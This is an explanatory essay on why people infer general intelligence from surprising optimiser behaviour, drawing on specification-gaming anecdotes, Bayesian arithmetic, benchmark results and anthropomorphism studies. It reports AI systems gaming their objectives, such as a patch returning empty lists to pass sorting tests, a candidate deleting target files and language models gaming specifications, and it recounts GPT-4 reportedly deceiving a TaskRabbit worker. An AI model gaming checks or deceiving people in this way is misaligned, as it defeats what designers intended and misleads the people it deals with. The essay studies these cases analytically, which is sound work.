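# How laypeople infer general intelligence from surprising optimiser behaviour

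## Optimisers, surprise and general intelligence

When a computer program does something unexpected, people who see it sometimes conclude that it is generally intelligent and expect it to do well at quite different work. Computer scientists have collected many cases of such surprising behaviour. Psychologists have studied how people judge minds and abilities, and pollsters have asked the public what it believes about artificial intelligence (AI), whether it trusts the technology and how far it wants governments to control it. These lines of research mostly developed separately, so anyone who wants to understand how one odd act by a machine leads to a belief about what machines can do has to combine their findings.

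### What an optimiser does

Many of the best-known surprises come from optimisers, which are systems that search possible actions or designs for those that score highest on a given measure. A person chooses the measure and starts the search, but nobody tells the program how to score well. This is much of the reason for using an optimiser, because the search can find answers that its builders would not have thought of.

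*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes a standard example from the AI company OpenAI, which was training a program to play a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. The company used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that the actions that led to more reward become more likely. Most players take the aim of CoastRunners to be finishing fast, ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a boat with a high score would race well.

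The trained program steered into an isolated lagoon and drove in a wide circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but on average scored 20 percent more than human players.

The scoring largely explains the boat's behaviour. By circling among targets that kept reappearing, the boat could collect points from them repeatedly, whereas following the course meant leaving them behind. Finishing earned no points in itself, so the training did not favour it.

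Researchers call it specification gaming when a program scores well on the measure as written but doesn't do what the designers wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) had gathered around 60 examples when they wrote *Specification gaming*. In one of them, a program was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, so it flipped the red brick over instead of stacking it.

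Many more cases come from digital evolution. The computer keeps a population of candidate designs, copies them with small random changes, scores each copy with a fitness function and builds the next generation from the high scorers. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers in the field for their stories, which until then had circulated mostly by word of mouth. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes.

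In one example from the 1990s, Karl Sims was evolving virtual creatures made of connected blocks, which he hoped would crawl or walk. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Their height let them gain speed as they fell, and some somersaulted on landing, which kept their speed up for longer. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

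GenProg is a system that repairs faulty software by evolving patches for it. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and a set of tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's patch made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list has nothing out of order, so the patch passed. In a different experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files, and one candidate deleted the files. Because there was nothing left to compare against, that candidate and all its rivals got perfect scores.

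Newer systems behave similarly. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) can score highly through actions its designers did not intend. Five of the eight involve no coding. Every model they tested gamed the specification at a non-negligible rate in most settings, and training models to reason by reinforcement learning raised the rate substantially.

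Optimisers can find loopholes in very different ways, though. According to *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), an agent that exploits a loophole in an instruction on purpose has to represent its own goals, infer the other party's, recognise that the two conflict, and notice that the instruction is ambiguous. Sims's creatures did none of this and were just the designs that scored well enough to survive.

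### Surprise depends on the observer

In this field "surprising behaviour" means behaviour to which the observer's own picture of the system gave a low probability. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare 18 mathematical definitions of surprise, and the one closest to this usage is Shannon surprise:

surprise = −log P(what happened, given what the observer believed beforehand)

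The smaller the probability, the larger the surprise. P here is the observer's probability, and the observer may have the world quite wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that a layperson who has watched a few boat races thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the boat will circle in a lagoon for the whole game. An engineer who has read the scoring rules and seen other programs do similar things puts the chance at one in four. Using base-2 logarithms, the same behaviour surprises the layperson by about 10 bits and the engineer by 2.

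Alan Turing wrote in a 1948 report, quoted in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025), that whether we see intelligence in a thing's behaviour depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One person might therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, does not.

Optimisers surprise engineers too. The people at OpenAI who trained the boat did not expect it to circle in the lagoon, and Sims did not expect his towers. Lehman and colleagues point out that many programs have outcomes nobody can predict without running them. They also warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once one knows about it. A reader who has just learned the scoring rules may find the boat's circling obvious, whether or not they would have predicted it.

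The low probability in the definition has to apply to the kind of act rather than its exact details. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) points out that when every possible outcome is equally improbable, the formula marks all of them as surprising, although people are surprised by none of them. For example, any particular hand of cards is very improbable, but an ordinary one surprises nobody. Similarly, people are surprised that the boat went in circles at all, not that it followed one exact path, which no observer could have predicted whatever it did.

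An observation can also startle people without changing their minds. Several of the measures that Modirshanechi and colleagues review track how far an observation shifts the observer's beliefs, which can differ from how improbable it seemed. An engineer astonished by the lagoon might quickly trace the behaviour to the scoring rule and keep almost the same view of the program, while an equally astonished layperson might decide that the program was something else altogether.

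### Malfunction, loophole and brilliance

Unexpected acts by machines have at least three sorts of cause, and from the outside they can look alike.

A machine sometimes surprises people because a part has failed. For example, a robot may drop what it is holding when a motor burns out. Laypeople do not usually treat this surprise by malfunction as a sign of intelligence.

Surprise by loophole is specification gaming, in which the system works and scores highly but its designers are unhappy with the result. The boat, the towers and the empty list are all examples. The border with malfunction is blurred, because a search keeps any accident that raises the score, including accidents in the scoring software. Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt, in 1997, evolved control software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search but got nearly perfect solutions almost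 at once. The search had exploited a fault in the simulator, which could not store very large numbers and rolled them over to zero. An extremely large braking force was therefore sometimes counted as no force at all, and the software received a perfect score.

An optimiser can also surprise its designers with a brilliant solution that they are glad to have. In another of the anecdotes, designers wanted a six-legged robot to have a large repertoire of gaits so that it could adapt if a leg broke. They ran a search for the fastest gait at every combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. One combination required that no foot ever touch the ground, which the team thought impossible. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

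The most famous case is AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go in March 2016. Google put the chance that a human would have played the program's 37th move in the second game at 1 in 10,000. Live commentators could not tell at first whether the move was brilliant or a computer bug, according to Gigaom's *AI Minute*. Lee had thought the program was merely a machine that calculated probabilities. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying, "But when I saw this move, I changed my mind," and he called the program creative.

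Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped Lego brick at two ends of one spectrum, and say they have no objective way to tell the two types of solution apart. In both cases, a search found an unusual way to get a high score. In Go, a high score means winning, which is what everybody wanted, but the brick was scored on the height of its underside, which was a poor stand-in for stacking.

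### General intelligence and skill at one task

General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations. This wording is adapted from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who reviewed more than 70 earlier definitions and in 2007 settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", as *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts. The definition requires this range, and the CoastRunners program pursued only one goal in one environment, so its score, however high, measures its skill at CoastRunners.

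The AI researcher François Chollet has used this distinction to criticise the standard tests for AI systems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his view that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without producing any general capacity to reason. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult across the abilities that psychologists test in people. It found the systems of 2025 narrower than such an adult overall but far better on some specific tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this sort of profile "jagged" in the *International AI Safety Report*.

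Researchers lean towards the same idea. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 303 researchers which criteria from a list mattered to their use of the word "intelligence". About 86% chose generalisation, meaning success with new types of data and situations, and about 83% chose each of adaptability and reasoning. Only 55% chose achieving defined goals, which is what an optimiser is built to do. In the same survey, 29% agreed that current systems built on language models were intelligent. The responses date from November 2024 to January 2025, and opinion may well have changed since.

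Laypeople emphasise different qualities from researchers. In *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023) asked 402 young American adults what "being intelligent" meant to them and sorted the free-text answers. Almost half mentioned knowledge. About 30% described several facets or kinds of intelligence, and 29% mentioned mastery, meaning a depth of ability or expertise. Creativity, the quality that Lee Sedol saw in Move 37, came up in 6% of the answers. These percentages are not directly comparable with the researchers', since people tick more items on a list than they think of unprompted. The question also didn't mention machines, and the answers date from 2020, before ChatGPT. Still, someone who thinks intelligence is largely knowing a lot and someone who thinks it is coping with the unfamiliar could agree on everything a program did and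 still disagree about how intelligent it is.

### The inference in four steps

With these terms in hand, the reasoning that leads from a surprising act to a belief in general intelligence looks like this:

1. The act was unexpected.
2. So something in the system planned it.
3. So the system is intelligent.
4. So it will do well elsewhere.

Someone watching the boat might reason as follows: "I did not expect the boat to abandon the race for the lagoon. It must have worked out that it would score more there. A program that can work that out is clever, and a program that clever could probably do a good deal besides boat races." Few people would spell this out. The second step, which credits the boat with planning, tends to be an impression rather than a conclusion, and is where anthropomorphism, the habit of ascribing human traits to non-human things, most obviously comes in.

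People who are surprised by an optimiser do not have to conclude that it has general intelligence. The commentators who wondered whether Move 37 was a bug were surprised by it but, for the moment, concluded nothing more. An observer can also accept that somebody planned the act and credit the programmers. Lee Sedol went from surprise to attributing creativity, which is a judgement about the program's mind or something close to it, but in that remark he did not predict how AlphaGo would do at anything except Go. Google, in the same post that celebrated the move, said that a machine able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks was still a long way off. It expected AlphaGo's methods to help with other problems, but that is a claim about what engineers could build next, not about what AlphaGo itself could do.

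One can also credit an optimiser with much of what people call intelligence without crediting it with planning. Lehman and colleagues call digital evolution creative, meaning that it produces things that are both original and effective, and they say in the same article that evolution has no foresight or intentions.

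## When surprising behaviour is evidence of general intelligence

Digital evolution produces surprising and effective designs without planning them, so a surprising act alone does not prove general intelligence. The act might still make general intelligence more probable, and how much more depends on what else could have produced the act.

### How much one act should count

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose an observer has narrowed things down to two possibilities: either the system has general ability, or it is a narrow optimiser that is good at one task and nothing else. The observer starts with some probability that the system is general (the prior), sees the act, and should end with a new probability (the posterior):

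P(general | act) = P(act | general) × P(general) ÷ [P(act | general) × P(general) + P(act | narrow) × P(narrow)]

The upright bar means "given". Suppose the prior for general ability is 10%, a general system would do this surprising thing 50% of the time, and a narrow optimiser would do it 20% of the time. The top line is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the bottom line is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.23, so the posterior is about 22%. Seeing the behaviour roughly doubles the probability that the system is general, but the system is still much more likely to be narrow.

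A second observer thinks a narrow optimiser would behave this way only 1% of the time. The denominator in Bayes' rule then falls to 0.059, and the posterior probability of general intelligence rises to about 85%.

The two observers saw the same act, started from the same prior and agreed about what general systems do. They disagreed only about how much a search can achieve without any general ability. If the true figure is 20%, the second observer is badly wrong. The mistake is easy to make, because someone who has never watched a search exploit a scoring rule has little reason to put the figure near 20%.

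How much the posterior changes depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, not on the size of the surprise. That ratio is 2.5 for the first observer and 50 for the second. If general and narrow systems would each do the act 1% of the time, the act would be very surprising (about 6.6 bits of Shannon surprise), but the posterior would stay at 10%.

Some surprising acts could even count against general ability. An observer might think that a general system would understand what its designers wanted, and so would exploit a loophole only 10% of the time, compared with 20% for a narrow system. With those numbers, the probability that the system is general drops to about 5%. I would be wary of relying on this argument, though it sounds plausible, because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that language models, which are far broader than a program that plays one video game, also game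 their specifications. Exploiting a loophole is probably weak evidence either way.

### Selection

These calculations assume the observer happened to see the act. More often, people hear about an act because it was striking. Suppose a narrow optimiser does something remarkable in 0.5% of its runs. Over 200 independent runs, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it does, the researchers report only that run.

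This changes the posterior a great deal. With the same 10% prior and 50% chance that a general system does the act in any one run, a reader who thinks the reported run was the only one will arrive at about 92% for general ability. A reader who knows about all 200 runs can instead use the probability that at least one of them would show the act, which is practically certain for a general system and 63% for a narrow one. This gives a posterior of only about 15%.

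The collections by Krakovna and colleagues and by Lehman and colleagues contain cases that somebody thought were worth reporting. They are good evidence that searches can produce surprising behaviour, but they don't include the total number of runs, so they can't show how often it happens. An evolutionary search also selects among thousands of candidates, so a design that was very improbable for any one candidate can be close to inevitable for the search as a whole.

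People who test language models use the same arithmetic under the name pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions that most people can answer, in families of four similar questions, and estimated how the models would do with four attempts at each question. For GPT-6 Luna, one of the weaker models, the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts at a family would succeed averaged 98.5%, and the chance that all 16 would succeed averaged 25.6%. Someone who saw only the best attempt would get a very different idea of the model from someone who saw all 16.

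Failures go through a similar filter. Kelly and colleagues started from social-media posts showing elementary mistakes by leading models. They then wrote new questions and kept those that at least one model had answered wrongly and that had what they call "Shock Value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in a system supposed to be so capable. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but anyone who knew AI only from such examples would underrate it.

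### Surprising steps towards a predictable end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has argued that intelligence and surprise are connected. In a post of 24 October 2008, which *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises* quotes, he called the unpredictability of intelligence a special kind of surprise, "not at all like noise or randomness".

Yudkowsky gives the example of playing chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. He can't predict Kasparov's moves, but he can give each legal move a probability. He then imagines a computer that picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Any given move is equally surprising from either opponent, but he expects to win if the computer plays something bizarre, whereas a bizarre move from Kasparov makes him worry that Kasparov has seen something he missed.

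So he can't judge his opponent's skill from his surprise, since he is equally surprised in both games. He is relying on what he already knows about the two players. His belief in Kasparov's skill lets him predict how the game will end, but not the individual moves. Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence* gives a more everyday example, in which a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, provided that his friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the city.

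This suggests a better test than surprise. The observer can check whether the system keeps reaching the same end by routes they could not have predicted. But many things pass this test, including thermostats. People can predict roughly how warm a room will be tonight without knowing exactly when the thermostat will switch the heating on. Yudkowsky thinks "intelligence" is too narrow a word for what the test identifies and prefers "optimization process", which also covers natural selection. An observer would have to see an optimiser reach many different ends in varied surroundings to find out whether it is general.

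The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a rule of thumb that looks closer to the lay inference. In an extract from *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) published by Mind Matters (2019), he suggests estimating surprise as proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent being predicted. Surprise also depends on what the observer knows, so we can't infer the gap from surprise alone. The boat surprises a layperson more than an engineer because they know different things about the scoring, although both are watching the same boat.

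### From one ability to many

An observer who correctly judges that a system is very good at one task must make a further inference to conclude that it is good at others. This inference is often reasonable when judging people, because scores on different mental tests correlate. A person who does well at verbal puzzles will probably do better than average at visual ones.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that this doesn't carry over to machines. At best, they say, the puzzles in IQ tests track a wider capacity only in humans. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they can cope with the real world as flexibly as a person can.

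Their deeper objection is to ranking intelligence on a single scale from dim to brilliant. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence by its range across goals and environments. There are endlessly many of both and no neutral way to weight them, so any overall score depends on which weights someone chooses. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar in people. On their view, neither one brilliant performance nor one ridiculous mistake can settle whether a system has general intelligence. Image classifiers can misread pictures that look clear to people, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

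The argument about weights seems right, but the choice of weights hardly matters if one system beats another at almost everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure. They also say that a single scale loses a lot of information only to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated. Researchers can measure how strongly abilities correlate in machines.

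The roboticist Rodney Brooks says laypeople confuse performance with competence. When a person does a task well, we have a good idea of what else they can do, and we are inclined to assume the same of a machine. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) recounts several such disputes. DeepMind trained a program to play Breakout, a video game in which the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and a widely shared video said that the program "realizes" that tunnelling through the wall works best. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the program had no idea what a wall or a tunnel was, and that systems of this type often fail when testers change the game slightly. Superhuman Go programs have also turned out to have a basic weakness that opponents can exploit.

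METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that people had prompted the model heavily and helped it along the way. If so, some of the competence the model seemed to show came from the testers.

Mitchell also describes a larger version of the same leap, from one impressive program to the future of the whole field. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called it the first-step fallacy, the assumption that AI research lies on a continuum leading to general intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021)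 lists it as the first of four fallacies behind overconfident predictions. The others are assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, describing programs in terms meant for human minds, and thinking that intelligence happens entirely in the brain.

The fallacy about words matters here because laypeople can take the second step of their inference directly from an expert's wording. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested using "G0034" instead, to see whether anyone would still be convinced that the program understood anything. Mitchell gives a more recent example from David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo. He said that in one game the program "thought it would win" only late in the game. A layperson who hears this from an expert could understandably suppose that AlphaGo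 has thoughts.

Dreyfus's warning has held up only in part. AlphaGo never learned to do anything but play Go, so anyone who inferred from Move 37 that it would be good at other things was wrong. But reinforcement learning, which helped make AlphaGo so strong, now also helps train language models to reason. A surprising result can therefore be decent evidence about a method but poor evidence about the program that produced it. In 2021 Mitchell thought the field was advancing in relatively narrow areas and the path to human-level AI was less clear, but the systems of 2026 are much broader than the ones she was describing.

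### Whether behaviour is evidence at all

Some critics argue that, because people are so quick to see minds in things, we should not treat a machine's behaviour as evidence of general cognitive abilities without a theoretical reason to think the machine has or lacks them. Rushing calls this the overattribution heuristic. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, for instance, think that a language model's fluent answers do not show understanding, because nothing connects its words to the things they refer to. Philosophers call that connection symbol grounding.

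Rushing tries to show that the heuristic has absurd consequences. Let H be the ability in question, E the event that the system passes a test, and A the theoretical feature, such as symbol grounding. Rushing translates the heuristic into four conditions:

1. P(H | E) = P(H). Passing the test does not, by itself, change the probability of the ability.
2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). If the system has the feature, passing makes the ability more likely.
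3. P(H | not E, not A) < P(H | not A). If the system lacks the feature, failing makes the ability less likely.
4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). If the system passes, having the feature makes the ability more likely.

Together these imply that P(A | not E) > P(A | E), meaning that a system that fails the test is more likely to have the feature than one that passes.

An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose that among systems with the feature, the ability is present in 80% of those that pass and 60% of those that fail. Among systems without it, the figures are 30% and 10%. Passing makes the ability more likely in both groups, so it can leave the overall probability unchanged only if the feature is rarer among systems that pass. If 20% of the systems that pass have the feature, then 60% of those that fail must have it for the ability to be 40% likely whether a system passes or fails. Rushing's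 own example is a trash can, which would become more likely to have symbol grounding after failing to answer our questions.

A milder heuristic would treat behaviour as very weak evidence. Rushing argues that this usually leads to the same absurdity, and that the way to avoid it is to hold that sophisticated behaviour is very common, which it isn't. Rushing thinks it is better to ask which causes could have produced the behaviour and how likely each of them is. If the behaviour is very unlikely on our favourite theory of cognition, we should trust that theory less. This follows from Bayes' rule, as in the example of the two observers.

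I think Rushing is right about the logic, but the heuristic still has some merit as advice for people who can't estimate the likelihoods.

In the earlier example, the correct posterior was 22%. A layperson who ignored the act would stay at 10%, 12 points too low. One who considered it but underestimated how likely narrow search was to produce it would end up at 85%, 63 points too high. Evaluators who have to catch dangerous abilities before a company releases a model are in a different position, because they know more about the system and ignoring a warning sign could cause serious harm.

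### General-purpose models in late 2026

The two hypotheses in the worked example, a general system and a narrow optimiser, suited the machines of 2016 fairly well but suit today's language models less well. These models write software, translate, answer questions about pictures and do advanced mathematics. In 2026, AI helped researchers make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The generalised Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, has also reportedly been formalised in the proof-checking language Lean.

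Kelly and colleagues mention both results, then describe what the same kind of model gets wrong. One of their questions is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to get all four questions in a family right on all four attempts, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Across all 18 models, about 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. In February, Bengio and colleagues had also named counting objects in an image and reasoning about physical space as weaknesses of leading systems.

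Individual human raters, working without calculators or other aids, correctly answered only 90.8% of the original questions, one from each family. Requiring 16 correct answers in a row is severe because small error rates compound. A model with an independent 99% chance of being right on each attempt would get all 16 right only about 85% of the time.

In one sense, the abilities of these models clearly go together, as human test scores do. Models that are more consistent on mathematical and algorithmic questions also tend to be more consistent on vision, and the two rankings of the 18 models have a correlation of about 0.9. This may be largely because newer and bigger models are better at most things, and all 18 came from just three companies, but it is still evidence against the idea that machine abilities are unrelated.

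A model that beats people at mathematics may not beat them at vision. Kelly and colleagues found that people and models are weak in different areas. People were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%), while the models scored 98% and 83%, which reverses the order. Only the order is comparable, because the two groups answered somewhat different sets of questions. Across 19 finer categories, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. A layperson who uses human difficulty to predict a model's errors could therefore do worse than someone who guesses.

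*HumanVQA* (2026) compares people and models on questions about images. On 518 questions, at least 85% of participants answered correctly when they knew what they were looking for. All eleven strong models solved 261 of these, and there were only two that nine or more models got wrong. The models therefore mostly failed on different questions, and few questions were easy for people but impossible for models. All eleven models also correctly answered 18 questions that at most half of the participants got right.

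A single failure can be misleading even about a model's ability on the task where it happened. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the other three, although all four required the same skill. In most families where one of the top 12 models failed at all, it failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time.

A layperson who sees a current chatbot do something unexpected and concludes that it has broad abilities will therefore often be right, even if the reasoning is poor. Someone who has already watched the model handle many kinds of work might reasonably start with a 90% probability that it is general in this sense. With the likelihoods from the first example, 50% for a general system and 20% for a narrow one, the surprising act raises that to about 96%. Nearly all of the support comes from the variety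 of work the observer had already seen. The observer would do better to test the model several times, with several photographs, to find out whether it can also count the mugs in a photograph.

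## Why unpredictable machines seem to have minds

People readily see a mind behind the surprising behaviour of machines, animals and even the weather. They can do this without knowing what a narrow search can do, although they would need some idea of that to judge how much the surprise should count as evidence. Seeing a mind is the second step of the lay inference, in which the observer moves from "I did not expect that" to "something in there planned it".

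Psychologists study this habit as anthropomorphism. The word can mean ascribing any human trait to something nonhuman, but many researchers use it more narrowly for ascribing humanlike mental states, such as intentions, beliefs and feelings. In this narrower sense, someone who thinks a computer is refusing to cooperate may be anthropomorphising it, but someone who calls it sluggish is not, because sluggishness is not unique to people.

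### Three reasons for seeing a mind

People anthropomorphise some things much more than others. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes a three-factor theory of when they do it.

The theory's first factor is elicited agent knowledge, meaning what a thing brings to mind. People know more about people than about gadgets or dogs, so they use that knowledge to make sense of unfamiliar things. Young children, who understand themselves before they understand much else, anthropomorphise animals a great deal. Human features encourage adults to anthropomorphise too, and Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* gives eyes and a voice as examples.

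The second is effectance motivation, the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. The third is the wish for company. Lonely people are more likely to see human qualities in their pets and gadgets.

Surprise works mainly through the second factor. People look for an explanation mostly when a machine does something they didn't expect, and human motives are the kind of explanation they know best. They can use a different explanation if a better one comes to mind, as it would for an engineer who has read the scoring rules of the boat-racing game.

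The classic demonstration is a short animated film that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944. It shows only geometric shapes moving about, but viewers told elaborate stories about them and described their characters. Heider later wrote that the film was "a chaos of juxtaposed items" to anyone who saw it purely as movement. Once viewers saw motives in it, the events fitted together.

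Heider and Simmel choreographed the shapes in their film. *The Brooms in Fantasia* (Harris and Fiske, 2008) correctly describes the motion as coordinated and nonrandom, while *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager) wrongly says the shapes moved randomly. Although the triangles had no minds, viewers were right that somebody had planned the movements.

A person who takes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which bases predictions on the laws of physics, and the design stance, which bases them on what the system was built to do. The design stance is enough for an alarm clock. Few people could predict anything about a chess program's play from its code, but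 an opponent can predict a good deal by supposing that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen.

The intentional stance works only if the observer picks the right goal. An observer who supposed that the CoastRunners boat wanted to win the race would have predicted its behaviour badly, while one who supposed that it wanted points would have done better. Neither prediction requires the boat to have wants as people do. Researchers have built a questionnaire around the stance, called the InStance Test. Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind* explains that the test uses 34 scenarios to find out whether people see a robot's behaviour as intentional or mechanistic.

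### Six studies of unpredictability

When the three-factor theory appeared, there was little direct evidence for its second factor. In one earlier study, people rated an unpredictable dog as more humanlike than a predictable one, but the dogs could have differed in other ways. In 2010, *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, reported six studies designed to provide more direct evidence.

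In one survey, 49 students marked on a line how often their computer or its software gave them problems, and on another line how far it appeared to "have a mind of its own". The two ratings had a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Another 63 students rated whether their computer behaved as if it had its own beliefs and desires, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with how often it gave them problems. These correlations do not show that the malfunctions caused the impression of a mind. Students who knew little about computers might have had more trouble with them and also been more likely to see a mind in them.

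Dennett thought a breakdown was a reason to switch to the physical stance and look for the broken part. Many computer users apparently blame the machine's mind instead. Harris (2020) suggests that this helps them keep a sense of control over the machine.

To test whether unpredictability makes machines seem to have minds, Waytz and colleagues asked 32 people to rate 30 robotic gadgets. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other, with no way to choose. Each participant saw half of the gadgets described as predictable and half as unpredictable, and the researchers swapped the halves between two groups, so differences between the gadgets could not explain the result.

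Participants then rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, and were told to take the questions literally. On a scale from 1 to 7, unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and predictable ones 1.69. The difference is statistically reliable, but it may not be due to unpredictability alone. The predictable Clocky obeys its owner and the unpredictable one does not, so the descriptions varied people's control over the gadget as well as their ability to predict it. The theory treats both as part of effectance motivation, but a layperson watching an optimiser can be surprised by the boat without losing control of it, since a spectator never had control.

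The researchers also considered whether people thought of humans simply because humans are unpredictable. They asked 39 other people, and 62% said that predictable movement was more typical of a human.

In the third study, 23 people in a brain scanner rated the same gadgets, plus two more, only on how far each had a mind of its own. They had first memorised which gadgets were unpredictable, and had to get every one right in a quiz. On a five-point scale, the average rating was 2.73 for unpredictable gadgets and 1.58 for predictable ones. One area at the front of the brain, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring anterior cingulate, was more active when participants thought about the unpredictable gadgets. People use this area when they think about other people's minds. Regions that respond to lifelike movement were not more active.

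Waytz and colleagues concluded that seeing a mind in a gadget "may not be mere metaphor". The brain scans are weaker evidence for this than they may appear. The researchers acknowledge that the same area also helps process rewards and prediction errors, so its activity alone does not show what a person is thinking. They looked for other regions whose activity rose and fell with it, and found a network that earlier work had linked to thinking about minds. This supports their conclusion, but the network is also active when people rest in a scanner with no particular task.

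In the fourth study, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. The program answered at random, with five yeses and five noes for some visitors and eight of one answer and two of the other for the rest. Ratings of Asimo's mind averaged 1.87 out of 5 when the answers were evenly split, 1.57 when they were mostly yes and 1.26 when they were mostly no. Ratings were higher for the even split than for the two uneven versions taken together, but in separate comparisons the difference was clear only against the version that mostly said no.

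The earlier studies varied the machine's behaviour or people's understanding of it. The fifth kept the behaviour the same and varied how much people wanted to predict it. Sixty-three people watched clips of a robot called R1 doing things like clearing dishes and taking a beer from a fridge. Each clip stopped before the action finished. Half of the participants had to predict what R1 would do next and earned a dollar for each correct answer, while the others just read the two possible outcomes. Those who made predictions rated R1 an average of 2.20 out of 7 for having a mind, compared with 1.65 for the others.

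This is the best evidence that wanting to predict a robot's behaviour matters in itself. But the paid group also tended to rate R1 as more efficient (5.00 against 4.38 out of 7), and the researchers could not show that payment affected ratings of mind more than ratings of ordinary qualities. So people who study a robot closely may just be more impressed by it in general.

The last study tested whether anthropomorphising things makes people feel that they understand and can predict them. Forty-two participants watched videos of a puppy, a sociable robot called Kismet, Clocky, and shapes like Heider and Simmel's. The researchers told them to think of two of these as humanlike and to describe the other two objectively. Participants felt that they understood and could predict the humanlike pair better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers did not check whether their predictions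 were any more accurate. If explaining behaviour by motives feels satisfying without being accurate, an observer who has decided that the boat is cunning may see no need to ask how the game awards points.

### Robots that fail and robots that cheat

Mubin and Bartneck (2015), in *Do as I say*, objected that earlier researchers had studied predictability without letting anyone interact with a real robot. One experiment, for example, had used a picture of a robot with text. Mubin and Bartneck built two robots from Lego and had people steer them around a course by voice. A hidden operator made the unpredictable version get about 30% of commands wrong, at moments the participant could not foresee.

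People anthropomorphised the unpredictable robots more, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07). The researchers calculated that, with data from only 23 people, the experiment had a 44% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so it doesn't confirm the earlier results or count much against them. The effect on patience was clearer, with participants spending less time on a tedious task to help a robot that had behaved unpredictably.

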